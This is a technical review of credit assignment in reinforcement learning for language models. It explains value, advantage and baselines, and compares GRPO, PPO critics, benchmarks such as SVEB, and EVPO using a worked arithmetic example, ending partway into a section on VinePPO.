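# Credit Assignment in Long Language-Model Rollouts and the Use of Hidden States as State Representations

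## Delayed reward, state value and hidden states

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions produced a result. In reinforcement learning, where a machine-learning system improves through trial and reward, the problem arises whenever the reward comes long after the choices that led to it. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, with checkers and chess programs in mind. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes him as writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

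Large language models have made the problem pressing again. Developers now train these models on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software repairs that must pass a set of tests. The model produces a complete attempt, called a rollout, and a program scores it at the end. This score, called the outcome reward, is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives rollout lengths of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-repair set-up, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

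A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that this is less than 0.0001 bits per token when a rollout is over 10,000 tokens long, compared with roughly 3 bits per token late in ordinary next-token training. These figures are upper bounds, and some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether a repair worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a blog comment. But the score applies to the rollout as a whole and doesn't identify which part of it led to success or failure.

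### Tokens and turns

Researchers usually describe text generation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the first state is the prompt x, and the state sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. The action is the next token yₜ, which is appended to the current state to form the next one. Every reward is zero until the model emits its end-of-sequence token, when it receives the outcome reward R. The policy π is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that all the randomness in this process comes from the policy, because the current state and the chosen token determine the next state.

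This stops being true once an environment responds. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat an agent's entire output in one turn, such as a search query or a tool call, as one large action. The environment then returns text, such as a search result or an error message, which is added to the history before the next turn. The environment's tokens are part of the state but not actions, so the model receives no credit for them. The probability of the agent's output in a turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ren and colleagues prove that the token-level and turn-level descriptions assign the same expected reward to the same policy, provided the reward and stopping rules match.

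Turns bring complications that single responses lack. Within a response the state grows one token at a time, but between turns a whole block of text the model didn't write is added at once. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), this irregularity makes it noisier to train a critic (a separate network that predicts future reward). The context doesn't always grow, either. In the *Agent-R1* (2025) framework, the environment may rebuild the context between turns and transform earlier turns instead of keeping them word for word. The context may also omit things that matter. For example, two agents can have identical transcripts but be working on machines with different files. Zhang therefore classes the agent setting as partially observed. Here "state" always means what the model has in its context, even when that leaves out part of the agent's situation.

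A reasoning step is a stretch of text, longer than a token but shorter than the complete response, that completes one part of the task, such as setting up an equation. Most methods that try to divide credit do so by step or turn.

### Four rollouts of one problem

This invented prompt illustrates the credit assignment problem: "Pens cost 3 euros and notebooks cost 5 euros. Someone buys 12 items for 46 euros. How many are notebooks?" The correct answer is 5. Four rollouts sampled from this prompt form a group, in which two succeed and two fail.

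Rollout A writes p + q = 12 and 3p + 5q = 46, where p is the number of pens and q the number of notebooks, and correctly gets q = 5. Rollout B writes the single equation 3(12 − q) + 5q = 46 and also gets 5. Rollout C works in words: twelve pens would cost 36 euros, and replacing a pen with a notebook adds 2 euros. This approach is equally sound, but C then miscalculates 46 − 36 as 12 and answers 6. Rollout D swaps the prices, writes 5p + 3q = 46, and answers 7 after making no errors in the algebra.

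Let m denote the correct setup in any of its three wordings, and n the faulty one. The example assumes that all three wordings leave the model in equally good positions. State-grouping methods, which let different states share one value estimate, depend on such equivalences. Rollouts A, B and C reach m, and D reaches n. The outcome reward marks both C and D as failures, although C went wrong in its arithmetic and D in its setup, so it doesn't identify which step of each rollout deserves the credit or blame.

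### Value and advantage

Three definitions turn this into a question about numbers. In each of them the current policy carries on to the end of the rollout.

V(s) = E[R | s], the value: the expected final reward from state s.

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a], the action value: the expected final reward from s if the next action is a.

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage: how much better a is than what the policy does on average in s.

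With a reward of 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability of eventual success. Because a token determines the next state, Q(s, a) equals the value of that state, and the token's advantage is the change in value it causes. Summing these changes over a rollout cancels the intermediate values and leaves R − V(x), the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The total credit is therefore fixed, and the intermediate values determine how it is divided among the tokens. The result for the four rollouts, each split into two steps, is as follows.

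| Rollout | Setup | Second step | Reward | Advantage of setup | Advantage of second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | correct algebra | 1 | V(m) − V(x) | 1 − V(m) |
| B | m | correct algebra | 1 | V(m) − V(x) | 1 − V(m) |
| C | m | arithmetic slip | 0 | V(m) − V(x) | −V(m) |
| D | n | correct algebra on a wrong equation | 0 | V(n) − V(x) | −V(n) |

If a sound setup raises the chance of success, C's first step deserves the same credit as A's and B's, and C's slip deserves all the blame. The further V(n) is below V(x), the more blame D's setup deserves. V(n) can be above zero, because the model may sometimes check its answer against the prices in the prompt and start again. If the policy nearly always checked, V(n) would be high, and most of the blame in D would move to the second step, where the model did not check. A value depends on both the text and the policy, so it changes as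 training changes the policy.

Deriving advantage from state values takes more care for agents, because the replies to their actions can vary. A search query may happen to return an unusually helpful page, which raises the value of the next state even if the query was no better than another. The query's advantage therefore has to be averaged over the replies it might have received.

Zhang defines credit more generally as the expected difference in reward between the action taken and a reference action, with everything before the action restored and everything after it following a stated procedure. The advantage is the case where the reference is a new sample from the policy. Other references, such as deleting the step, measure different quantities, so two credit-assignment methods may disagree only because they use different references.

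Ren and colleagues studied how a critic's value predictions varied within 2,048 rollouts of a search agent, which contained 16,323 turns in total. In the median rollout, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in predicted value, and differences between tokens of the same turn accounted for the rest. This suggests that the turn is a sensible unit of credit for agents, although the evidence comes from one training run and the critic's predictions may be smoother than the true values.

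The four rollouts don't directly give V(x), V(m) or V(n). The obvious way to estimate a state's value is to sample many new continuations from it and average their rewards. This average is the state's Monte Carlo value. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such averages, with 20 continuations per state, as the reference for evaluating estimates that take less compute.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

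Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the expected reward J(θ) rises. The basic estimator, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

∇J = E[ R ∇log π(y | x) ],

where y is the whole response. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the formula raises the probability of every token in a rollout in proportion to the rollout's reward. In the example it would push up everything in A and B, useful or not, and learn nothing from C and D, whose reward is zero. On average this is still the right direction, but individual samples are very noisy. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

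∇J = E[ (R − b) ∇log π(y | x) ].

When the baseline b is between 0 and 1, training makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value of the prompt is close to the best choice of b for reducing noise. GRPO, the most common method, uses the group's average reward as the baseline, and PPO uses a critic.

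A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the proof takes two lines:

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x)

= b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all possible responses. Their probabilities always add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

The second line holds only if b can be moved outside the sum. If b depends on y, it has to stay inside, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains for single actions, and the term generally does not vanish. Training then optimizes the expected value of R − b(y) instead of the expected reward. For example, if b is a perfect prediction of the reward made from the finished response, R − b is zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing. An accurate predictor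 can therefore be a useless baseline, which matters for methods that estimate reward from the model's own internal activity.

According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), the baseline for a token may depend on everything before that token, on a reference solution, and on the other rollouts in the group and their rewards. It may not depend on later tokens of the same rollout, that rollout's realised reward, or any feedback that arrives afterwards. A value estimate V(sₜ) meets this condition even when it is badly wrong, so using it as a baseline can make the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. If a method also replaces the final reward R with an estimate of later value, errors in that estimate can bias the gradient.

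The group average includes the rollout's own reward and so depends on the response, but this common violation is harmless. Han and Hu show that with G rollouts, the resulting gradient is (G − 1)/G times the one from averaging only the other rollouts' rewards. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) contains the same result for groups of agent turns. With four rollouts, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to three quarters of its size, and a larger learning rate makes up for this.

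### Hidden states

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly with information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for a given token after a given layer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) write it as h(sₜ, l) in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, where sₜ is the state and l is the layer. The final layer's vector at the last position yields the probabilities of the next token. The model already computes all the others while generating text, so reading them takes little extra computation.

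Using hidden states requires choosing a layer and a token position. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the last token the agent emitted after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of a 40-layer model. Choi and colleagues use one layer and average the vectors over the last few tokens of the prompt, and separately over the last few tokens of the reasoning. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so one read just before a token can be used in a baseline for that token, but one read at the end of the reasoning can't be used in a baseline for the reasoning that came before.

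In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain why a single vector might carry useful information about thousands of tokens of context. Two contexts may lead to the same prediction now but different ones fifty tokens later. A model that discarded the difference would predict less accurately at that later point, so training on the next token rewards keeping whatever bears on the entire future. They tested this on small transformers trained on strings from random processes with known inner workings, for which one can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each string. A linear map from the model's vectors recovered those beliefs. For one process, in which many distinct beliefs imply the same next symbol, the map needed all layers together, so the last layer is not necessarily the best place to look. Distances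 between the recovered beliefs tracked the true ones closely (R² of 0.95) and tracked differences in next-symbol prediction much less well (0.31).

These processes had three to five inner conditions and alphabets of two or three symbols. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect that the full set of beliefs would not fit in the vector, so a model would have to compress it. The compression may not keep the information that determines success on a mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues nonetheless treat hidden states as a general-purpose representation of states, arguing similarly that next-token training is a form of representation learning. More direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a probe, a small network that predicts the reward from the hidden state. Before the first token of the answer, its predictions separated later successes from failures moderately well.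 At the end of the response, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, stayed mostly above 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. By then the model has already written its answer, but most credit assignment has to happen in the middle of the response.

In one sense, hidden states lose no information about the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, two different texts almost surely give different vectors at their last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. A, B and C therefore have three different vectors at m, so a method can at best find that these vectors are close. The theorem doesn't establish which texts have close vectors. In the written text, A's second equation differs from D's only in the order of two digits, while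 C's setup contains no equation.

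## Group averages and learned critics

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO with its critic has been the dominant approach, but recent work favours methods without one, such as GRPO. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a critic takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of compute to train, and that researchers judged its estimates too unreliable to justify this. They list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1, all from 2025, among the systems trained without a critic. ByteDance trained Seed1.5-Thinking, also from 2025, with one.

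### Group-relative credit

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model samples G rollouts from one prompt, a program gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the rollout gets this same number.

In the example, the mean reward is 0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, every token of A and B gets an advantage of +0.5, and every token of C and D gets −0.5. C's sound setup is therefore penalized as much as its arithmetic slip, and D's correct algebra as much as its swapped prices. The standard deviation of these four rewards is also 0.5, so dividing by it would only double the advantages. The division has a larger effect on lopsided groups. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage rises from 0.875 to about 2.65. If all rollouts get the same reward, every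 advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses the version of GRPO without the division. It concludes that GRPO separates good rollouts from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. If a rollout succeeds because of a single step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step.

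The advantages enter an objective that limits how far each update can go. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, write it as

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ( min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ].

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i, and ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Clipping stops the advantage from contributing to a token's gradient once ρᵢₜ rises above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when it is negative (ε is often 0.2). The last term penalises drift from a fixed reference model, and many recent set-ups omit it. The factor 1/Tᵢ divides a rollout's credit by its length, so a token in a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed rollout of 1,000.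 Some versions divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives all tokens equal weight.

### Cancellation between rollouts

Uniform credit is right on average. Suppose the model reaches the sound setup m in three quarters of its rollouts, succeeds from there two times in three, and never recovers from the faulty setup n. Then V(x) = 1/2, V(m) = 2/3 and V(n) = 0, so the true advantage of a sound setup is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. GRPO gives the sound setup +1/2 in A, +1/2 in B and −1/2 in C, which also average to 1/6. C is penalized despite its sound setup, but without that penalty the average would be +1/2, three times the true advantage.

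GRPO also gives the correct expected gradient for the second steps. From m, correct algebra has a true advantage of +1/3 and the slip has −2/3. GRPO assigns +1/2 and −1/2, which is 1/6 more in both cases. Adding the same number to the advantage of every action available in a state only changes the baseline, so the expected gradient stays the same. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that a reward for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens.

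Uniform credit therefore adds noise. The noise averages out over many rollouts, but a single update contains only a few from each prompt. Within that update, C's penalty offsets the excess reward for A's and B's setups only if all three push the model's parameters in similar directions.

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability of every token before and after a GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their rollout's advantage, and the proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens were about the same in successful and failed rollouts. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on successful rollouts, so it comes from the interaction between successful and failed rollouts.

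To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probability of token j by

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) ( Aⱼ ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ_{k≠j} Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ),

where η is the learning rate, N the number of tokens in the batch, Aⱼ the advantage token j inherits from its rollout, and gⱼ the gradient of its log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own credit. The sum is the effect of every other token's credit, and it can outweigh the first term.

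Computing these inner products for the full model takes a lot of computation, so Cheng and colleagues used only the gradient of the output layer. For that layer, the inner product is the product of two factors, the first of which is the inner product of the two tokens' hidden states. The second is usually close to zero for different tokens. For two occurrences of the same token, it equals (1 − p)(1 − p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities the model assigned to them. This is 0.25 if both probabilities are 50% and 0.0001 if both are 99%. Strong interactions should therefore occur mainly between identical tokens that have similar hidden states and probabilities well below 1.

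They checked this by leaving selected tokens out of the update. Leaving out random tokens was as likely to raise a given token's log-probability as to lower it. Leaving out identical, low-confidence tokens lowered it about 75% of the time, whether they updated only the output layer or the full model.

This leads to the cancellation hypothesis, which says that tokens appearing equally in successful and failed rollouts receive opposing updates that cancel, while tokens more typical of successes keep their reinforcement. If A and D both write p + q = 12, the +0.5 and −0.5 on those tokens roughly cancel. The equations that follow differ in the order of 3 and 5, so the updates there do not cancel, and the model can learn the distinction it needs. C's setup is correct, but it is in words and shares few tokens with A's and B's equations, so little in the group offsets its −0.5. The update makes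 C's wording less likely, and only later successes with similar wording will correct this.

Cheng and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the surviving updates favour useful tokens. Training on successes alone mostly boosted formatting and template tokens, whereas GRPO put more of the boost on content words and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps. They also estimated individual tokens' advantages by sampling continuations from just before and just after each one. Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher average advantages than tokens it suppressed, in both successful and failed rollouts.

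The difference is small enough to be plotted in thousandths. This is not surprising, since a single token seldom changes the chance of success by much, but the signal is faint compared with a uniform credit of ±0.5. The difference grew with the number of rollouts per prompt, and it shrank, sometimes turning negative, when nearly all rollouts failed or nearly all succeeded. This is a problem for long, difficult tasks, where most rollouts fail and finer credit is most needed.

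Training software often scatters the rollouts of one prompt over several updates, which weakens any cancellation. Cheng and colleagues kept each prompt's rollouts in one update and balanced the number of successes and failures in each update. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B. The largest gain was for the model whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed, so much of it may come from avoiding the collapse. Balanced batches could also help simply because they contain fewer one-sided groups. The results are therefore consistent with a benefit from cancellation but don't isolate its effect.

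Other results suggest that failed rollouts help only modestly. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), training on successes alone lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Cancellation also can't remove an error that occurs only in successful rollouts. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination, where a rollout succeeds despite a locally wrong token and uniform credit reinforces the mistake.

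Some methods sample only one rollout per prompt and so give up cancellation within the group. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes one such method for agents and notes that it also penalises useful intermediate steps in failed rollouts. An optional remedy penalises only the tokens at which the model was most uncertain. This uses uncertainty to guess where the decisions lie, but it doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

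### The value-gradient argument

Asadulaev and colleagues look for hidden credit in a different place, the backward pass that computes the gradient. They start from an idealised rollout in which everything is differentiable: each action is a smooth function of the state and some outside noise, and the reward is a smooth function of states and actions. Backpropagation then carries a vector back from the reward through each earlier state. This vector, the costate, is

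cₜ = ∂Rₜ/∂sₜ,

where Rₜ is the reward still to come from time t. It describes how that reward would change if the state changed slightly. Averaged over the noise, the costate equals the slope of the value function:

E[cₜ | sₜ = s] = ∂V(s)/∂s.

In this idealised setting, an update without a critic still carries information about value.

In real text generation, choosing a token is not differentiable, so gradients cannot pass through the chosen tokens. But attention gives later positions direct access to the hidden states of earlier ones, and backpropagation can carry gradients through these connections. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the gradient reaching an earlier hidden state therefore approximates the costate. They bound the error at each token by C√(H/log|V|), where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and C is a constant that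 depends on the size of the token embeddings. The error is therefore small where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

The bound is loosest at uncertain tokens, which include many of the choices that decide whether a rollout succeeds. The errors also add up over all later tokens and can grow as they pass back through the chain. A more basic problem is that the backward pass in GRPO starts from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens multiplied by the rollout's advantage, rather than from the gradient of a reward. In C, that advantage is −0.5 at every token. Attention carries blame from the slip back to the hidden states of the setup, but it also carries blame back from every correct token, and nothing in the calculation identifies the slip as the cause.

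The experiment is better evidence for a way of choosing checkpoints than for an explanation of GRPO's success on long tasks. It used checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, taken between 50,000 and 1 million steps into pretraining. The task was to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the right label. Asadulaev and colleagues predicted each checkpoint's gain from 10 to 30 GRPO updates by combining the strength of its costate signal with its remaining room for improvement. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Adding the checkpoint's initial reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with its final reward. The researchers call the set-up "partially toy-like". The answer is one token long, so there is no credit to divide over a long rollout, and the differentiable reward avoids the gap between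 theory and practice that a pass/fail score creates.

### PPO's critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the same clipping as GRPO but computes advantages using a critic. As *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes, the critic starts from the same language model as the policy, with an output head that produces a single number. At every token, it predicts the value V(sₜ) from the text so far. Training updates the critic's whole network, whereas the small probes estimate value from the policy's own hidden states.

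The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward for that token and γ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. With a single reward at the end, δₜ is the change in the critic's prediction caused by one token. At the last token it is the outcome reward minus the last prediction. If the critic were perfect, δₜ would be exactly the token's advantage.

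Critics are far from perfect, so PPO combines the errors from the current token onwards. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives the usual formula, called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the advantage is just δₜ, so any error in the critic's next prediction directly affects it. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise to the policy gradient but don't bias it.

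The next table applies this to the four rollouts, using the values assumed earlier and treating each step as one action. The calculation assumes a perfect critic, which gives the true advantages when λ = 0.

| Rollout | Step | Perfect critic, λ = 0 | Perfect critic, λ = 1 | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | sound setup | +1/6 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| A and B | correct algebra | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/2 |
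| C | sound setup | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| C | arithmetic slip | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| D | faulty setup | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| D | correct algebra | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

With λ = 1, even a perfect critic penalises C's sound setup, as GRPO does, because the advantage still includes everything that went wrong afterwards. It does not penalise D's algebra, because its value estimate is already low by the time D reaches that step. C's setup can get positive credit in its own rollout only if λ is lower, and the result then depends on the critic's accuracy.

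This trade-off becomes severe in long rollouts. The outcome reward enters GAE through the last TD error, and its weight in a token's advantage shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between that token and the end. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the weight is about 0.006 after 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000. An early token in a long rollout therefore gets almost all its credit from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If those predictions are flat, its advantage is close to zero whether the rollout succeeds or fails. For the reward to keep half its weight over 10,000 tokens, λ would have to be about 0.99993. Treating each turn as one action preserves much more of the weight. Over 64 turns, the average in the software-repair set-up mentioned earlier, λ = 0.95 leaves a weight of about 0.04.

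The decay also affects the critic's training. Chen and colleagues give the critic's target as V(sₜ) + Âₜ. With λ = 1 this is the outcome reward, but with λ = 0.95 the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, so information about the outcome takes many updates to reach the early tokens. They note that in DeepSeek-R1's experiments PPO consistently performed better with λ = 1 than with 0.95.

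### How much critics learn

Li and colleagues trace the view that critics' estimates are unreliable in language-model training to VinePPO, a method that replaces the critic with fresh continuations sampled from intermediate states. Chen and colleagues set out to measure this unreliability with their State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB).

The benchmark consists of intermediate states picked at random positions in rollouts from a fixed model. The reference value for each state is its Monte Carlo value from 20 continuations. An estimator's score is the mean absolute difference between its predictions and these reference values, so lower is better. The benchmark keeps only problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time. The benchmark's five parts cover mathematics problems with many intermediate numbers, general mathematics, science, general questions, and Python programming.

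The main test of PPO used the first part, with about 1,000 problems and 5,000 states. Both the actor (the model that generates the text) and the critic started from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chen and colleagues froze the actor and trained only the critic, so the values the critic had to learn stayed fixed, unlike in normal training.

On unseen data, the critic's error was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 rollouts, the baseline GRPO would use. On its training data, the critic's error fell only to 0.152 and 0.158. Its predictions clustered closely around the group average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic collapses to the group average and adds almost no information about individual states. Results on science questions were similar. The error on unseen data was 0.220 for the critic and 0.215 for the group average, although training on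 the same data lowered the critic's error to 0.198.

The reference values are noisy. When the true value is 0.5, an average of 20 pass/fail results has a standard error of √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, so a perfect estimator would show a mean absolute error of roughly 0.09 on such states. This noise makes real differences between methods look smaller, but it doesn't explain why the critic failed to beat the group average, because every method is scored against the same values. The critic also had room to improve. In a version of the test with a 3-billion-parameter actor, averaging two fresh continuations gave an error of 0.133, against 0.159 for a critic trained on the data.

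The comparison also favours the group average more than ordinary training would. The average came from 40 scored rollouts of the same problem, whereas the critic in the unseen condition had to estimate the problem's difficulty from its text. GRPO groups are often much smaller, and with eight rollouts the standard error of the average can reach 0.18, compared with 0.08 for 40. A critic that only estimates a problem's difficulty may therefore be a useful baseline when sampling large groups would take too much compute, though it wouldn't help divide credit within a rollout.

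Li and colleagues found that a critic can learn more than this if it trains for longer. Their critic came from a PPO run on Qwen3-4B with about 560,000 scored rollouts. They tested how well it ranked different attempts at the same problem, which a group average can't do because it gives every attempt the same value. Over nine checkpoints, the AUC for complete attempts rose from 0.765 to 0.842, so the collapse in SVEB is not inevitable.

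Early in a rollout, even this well-trained critic behaves much like a group average. After 256 tokens, its AUC across all problems was already 0.958, mostly because it distinguished hard problems from easy ones, but its ranking of attempts at the same problem was near chance. Its AUC within a problem reached 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 after 4,096. The early rankings may be poor partly because attempts at the same problem have similar chances of success at that point. But if one of them has already made a mistake like D's, the critic will usually miss it.

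A critic can also rank attempts well without giving accurate values. The cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 between checkpoints, although no probability can exceed 1. Li and colleagues found that, among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower (correlation −0.43). When they used the critic's raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 training steps. In a baseline with λ = 1, this length bias would only add noise. With a lower λ, the critic's predictions could fall just because the model kept reasoning, and training would penalize the tokens responsible.

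### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning to the reward decay described above and to value initialisation bias, a mismatch between the critic's predictions and the policy at the start of training. Because of this mismatch, the first updates can destroy the model's tendency to reason at length. The proposed method, VC-PPO, uses value pretraining, which trains the critic on the initial policy before the policy changes. It also calculates GAE separately for the policy and the critic. The critic can then learn with λ = 1, for example, so that the outcome reaches every token at full strength, while the policy uses a lower λ to reduce noise. VC-PPO did significantly better than ordinary PPO on competition mathematics, programming problems and graduate-level science questions.

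VAPO, another PPO variant from 2025, also uses value pretraining. *Start Classifying* lists this as one of several changes in VAPO, including group sampling and a clipping range that differs for increases and decreases in probability. Because VAPO combines these changes, a good overall result shows little about how much the critic contributed. Chen and colleagues object that both VC-PPO and VAPO still need a critic about as large as the actor. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* uses several small critics instead, each trained on a different share of the prompts. *Start Classifying* changes the critic's task from predicting a single number to classification.

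Li and colleagues dispute that the critic caused PPO's instability. Their early runs failed when they made between 2 and 16 updates on each batch of rollouts, with the policy becoming either almost deterministic or increasingly random. With one update per batch, training remained stable for hundreds of steps. However, the final stage of PPO raised the average score on four benchmarks only from 40.0% to 41.8%, and none of their runs used GRPO with the same verified rewards, so it remains unclear whether a critic is worth using.

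Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, compare the two directly and propose to switch between them during training. Their criterion is explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(R − V(s)) / Var(R),

which measures how much of the variation in reward the critic accounts for. If the critic's errors are independent of the chance events still to come, this equals

EV = (σ²_value − σ²_error) / (σ²_value + σ²_chance).

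Here σ²_value is the variance of the true values across states, σ²_error is the variance of the critic's errors, and σ²_chance is the variance in reward that remains once the state is known. EV is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values. When EV is negative, the group average is the less noisy baseline.

In the four rollouts, a perfect critic evaluated just after the setup would have an EV of 1/3, because the outcome still depends heavily on chance in the remaining algebra. A critic that always predicted the group average of 0.5 would have an EV of zero. EV therefore directly tests for the collapse seen in SVEB, provided that all the rollouts come from one prompt. Across many prompts, a critic can get a positive EV just by predicting lower values for harder problems.

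EVPO calculates EV for each group at every training step. It uses the critic when EV is positive and the group average otherwise. Pan and colleagues compared it with PPO and GRPO on two grid-based puzzle games (Sokoban and FrozenLake), the simulated shopping site WebShop, and competition mathematics. The figures are the best success rates reached during training.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
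| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

In models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, and the two did about equally well on mathematics. A critic may be more useful when an action visibly changes the situation, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out. Each evaluation used only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

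Other experiments support the idea that the critic's quality is what matters. On Sokoban, EV and the success rate both stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand made the policy learn faster, which independently supports value pretraining. Adding noise to a fully trained critic's predictions made performance steadily worse. A switching threshold of zero worked best among those Pan and colleagues tried between −0.2 and 0.2.

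The proof that EVPO is never noisier than the better of the two baselines applies to the true EV, but EVPO has to estimate EV from a small group of rollouts. It computes that estimate from the same rewards it then subtracts the baseline from, so the choice of baseline depends slightly on each rollout's own outcome, which can introduce a small bias. EVPO also needs as much memory as PPO, because it has to keep training the critic even while it uses the group average.

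## Resampling from an intermediate state and judging actions in hindsight

Monte Carlo values, which SVEB uses only as a reference, can also replace the critic during training, but this requires sampling new continuations from each state. Hindsight methods avoid this sampling by using finished rollouts to estimate how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. In their basic forms, neither approach requires determining which states are similar.

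### VinePPO

VinePPO, first released in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the critic. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, feed the text so far back to the current model and sample K continuations from each state:

V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ),

Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

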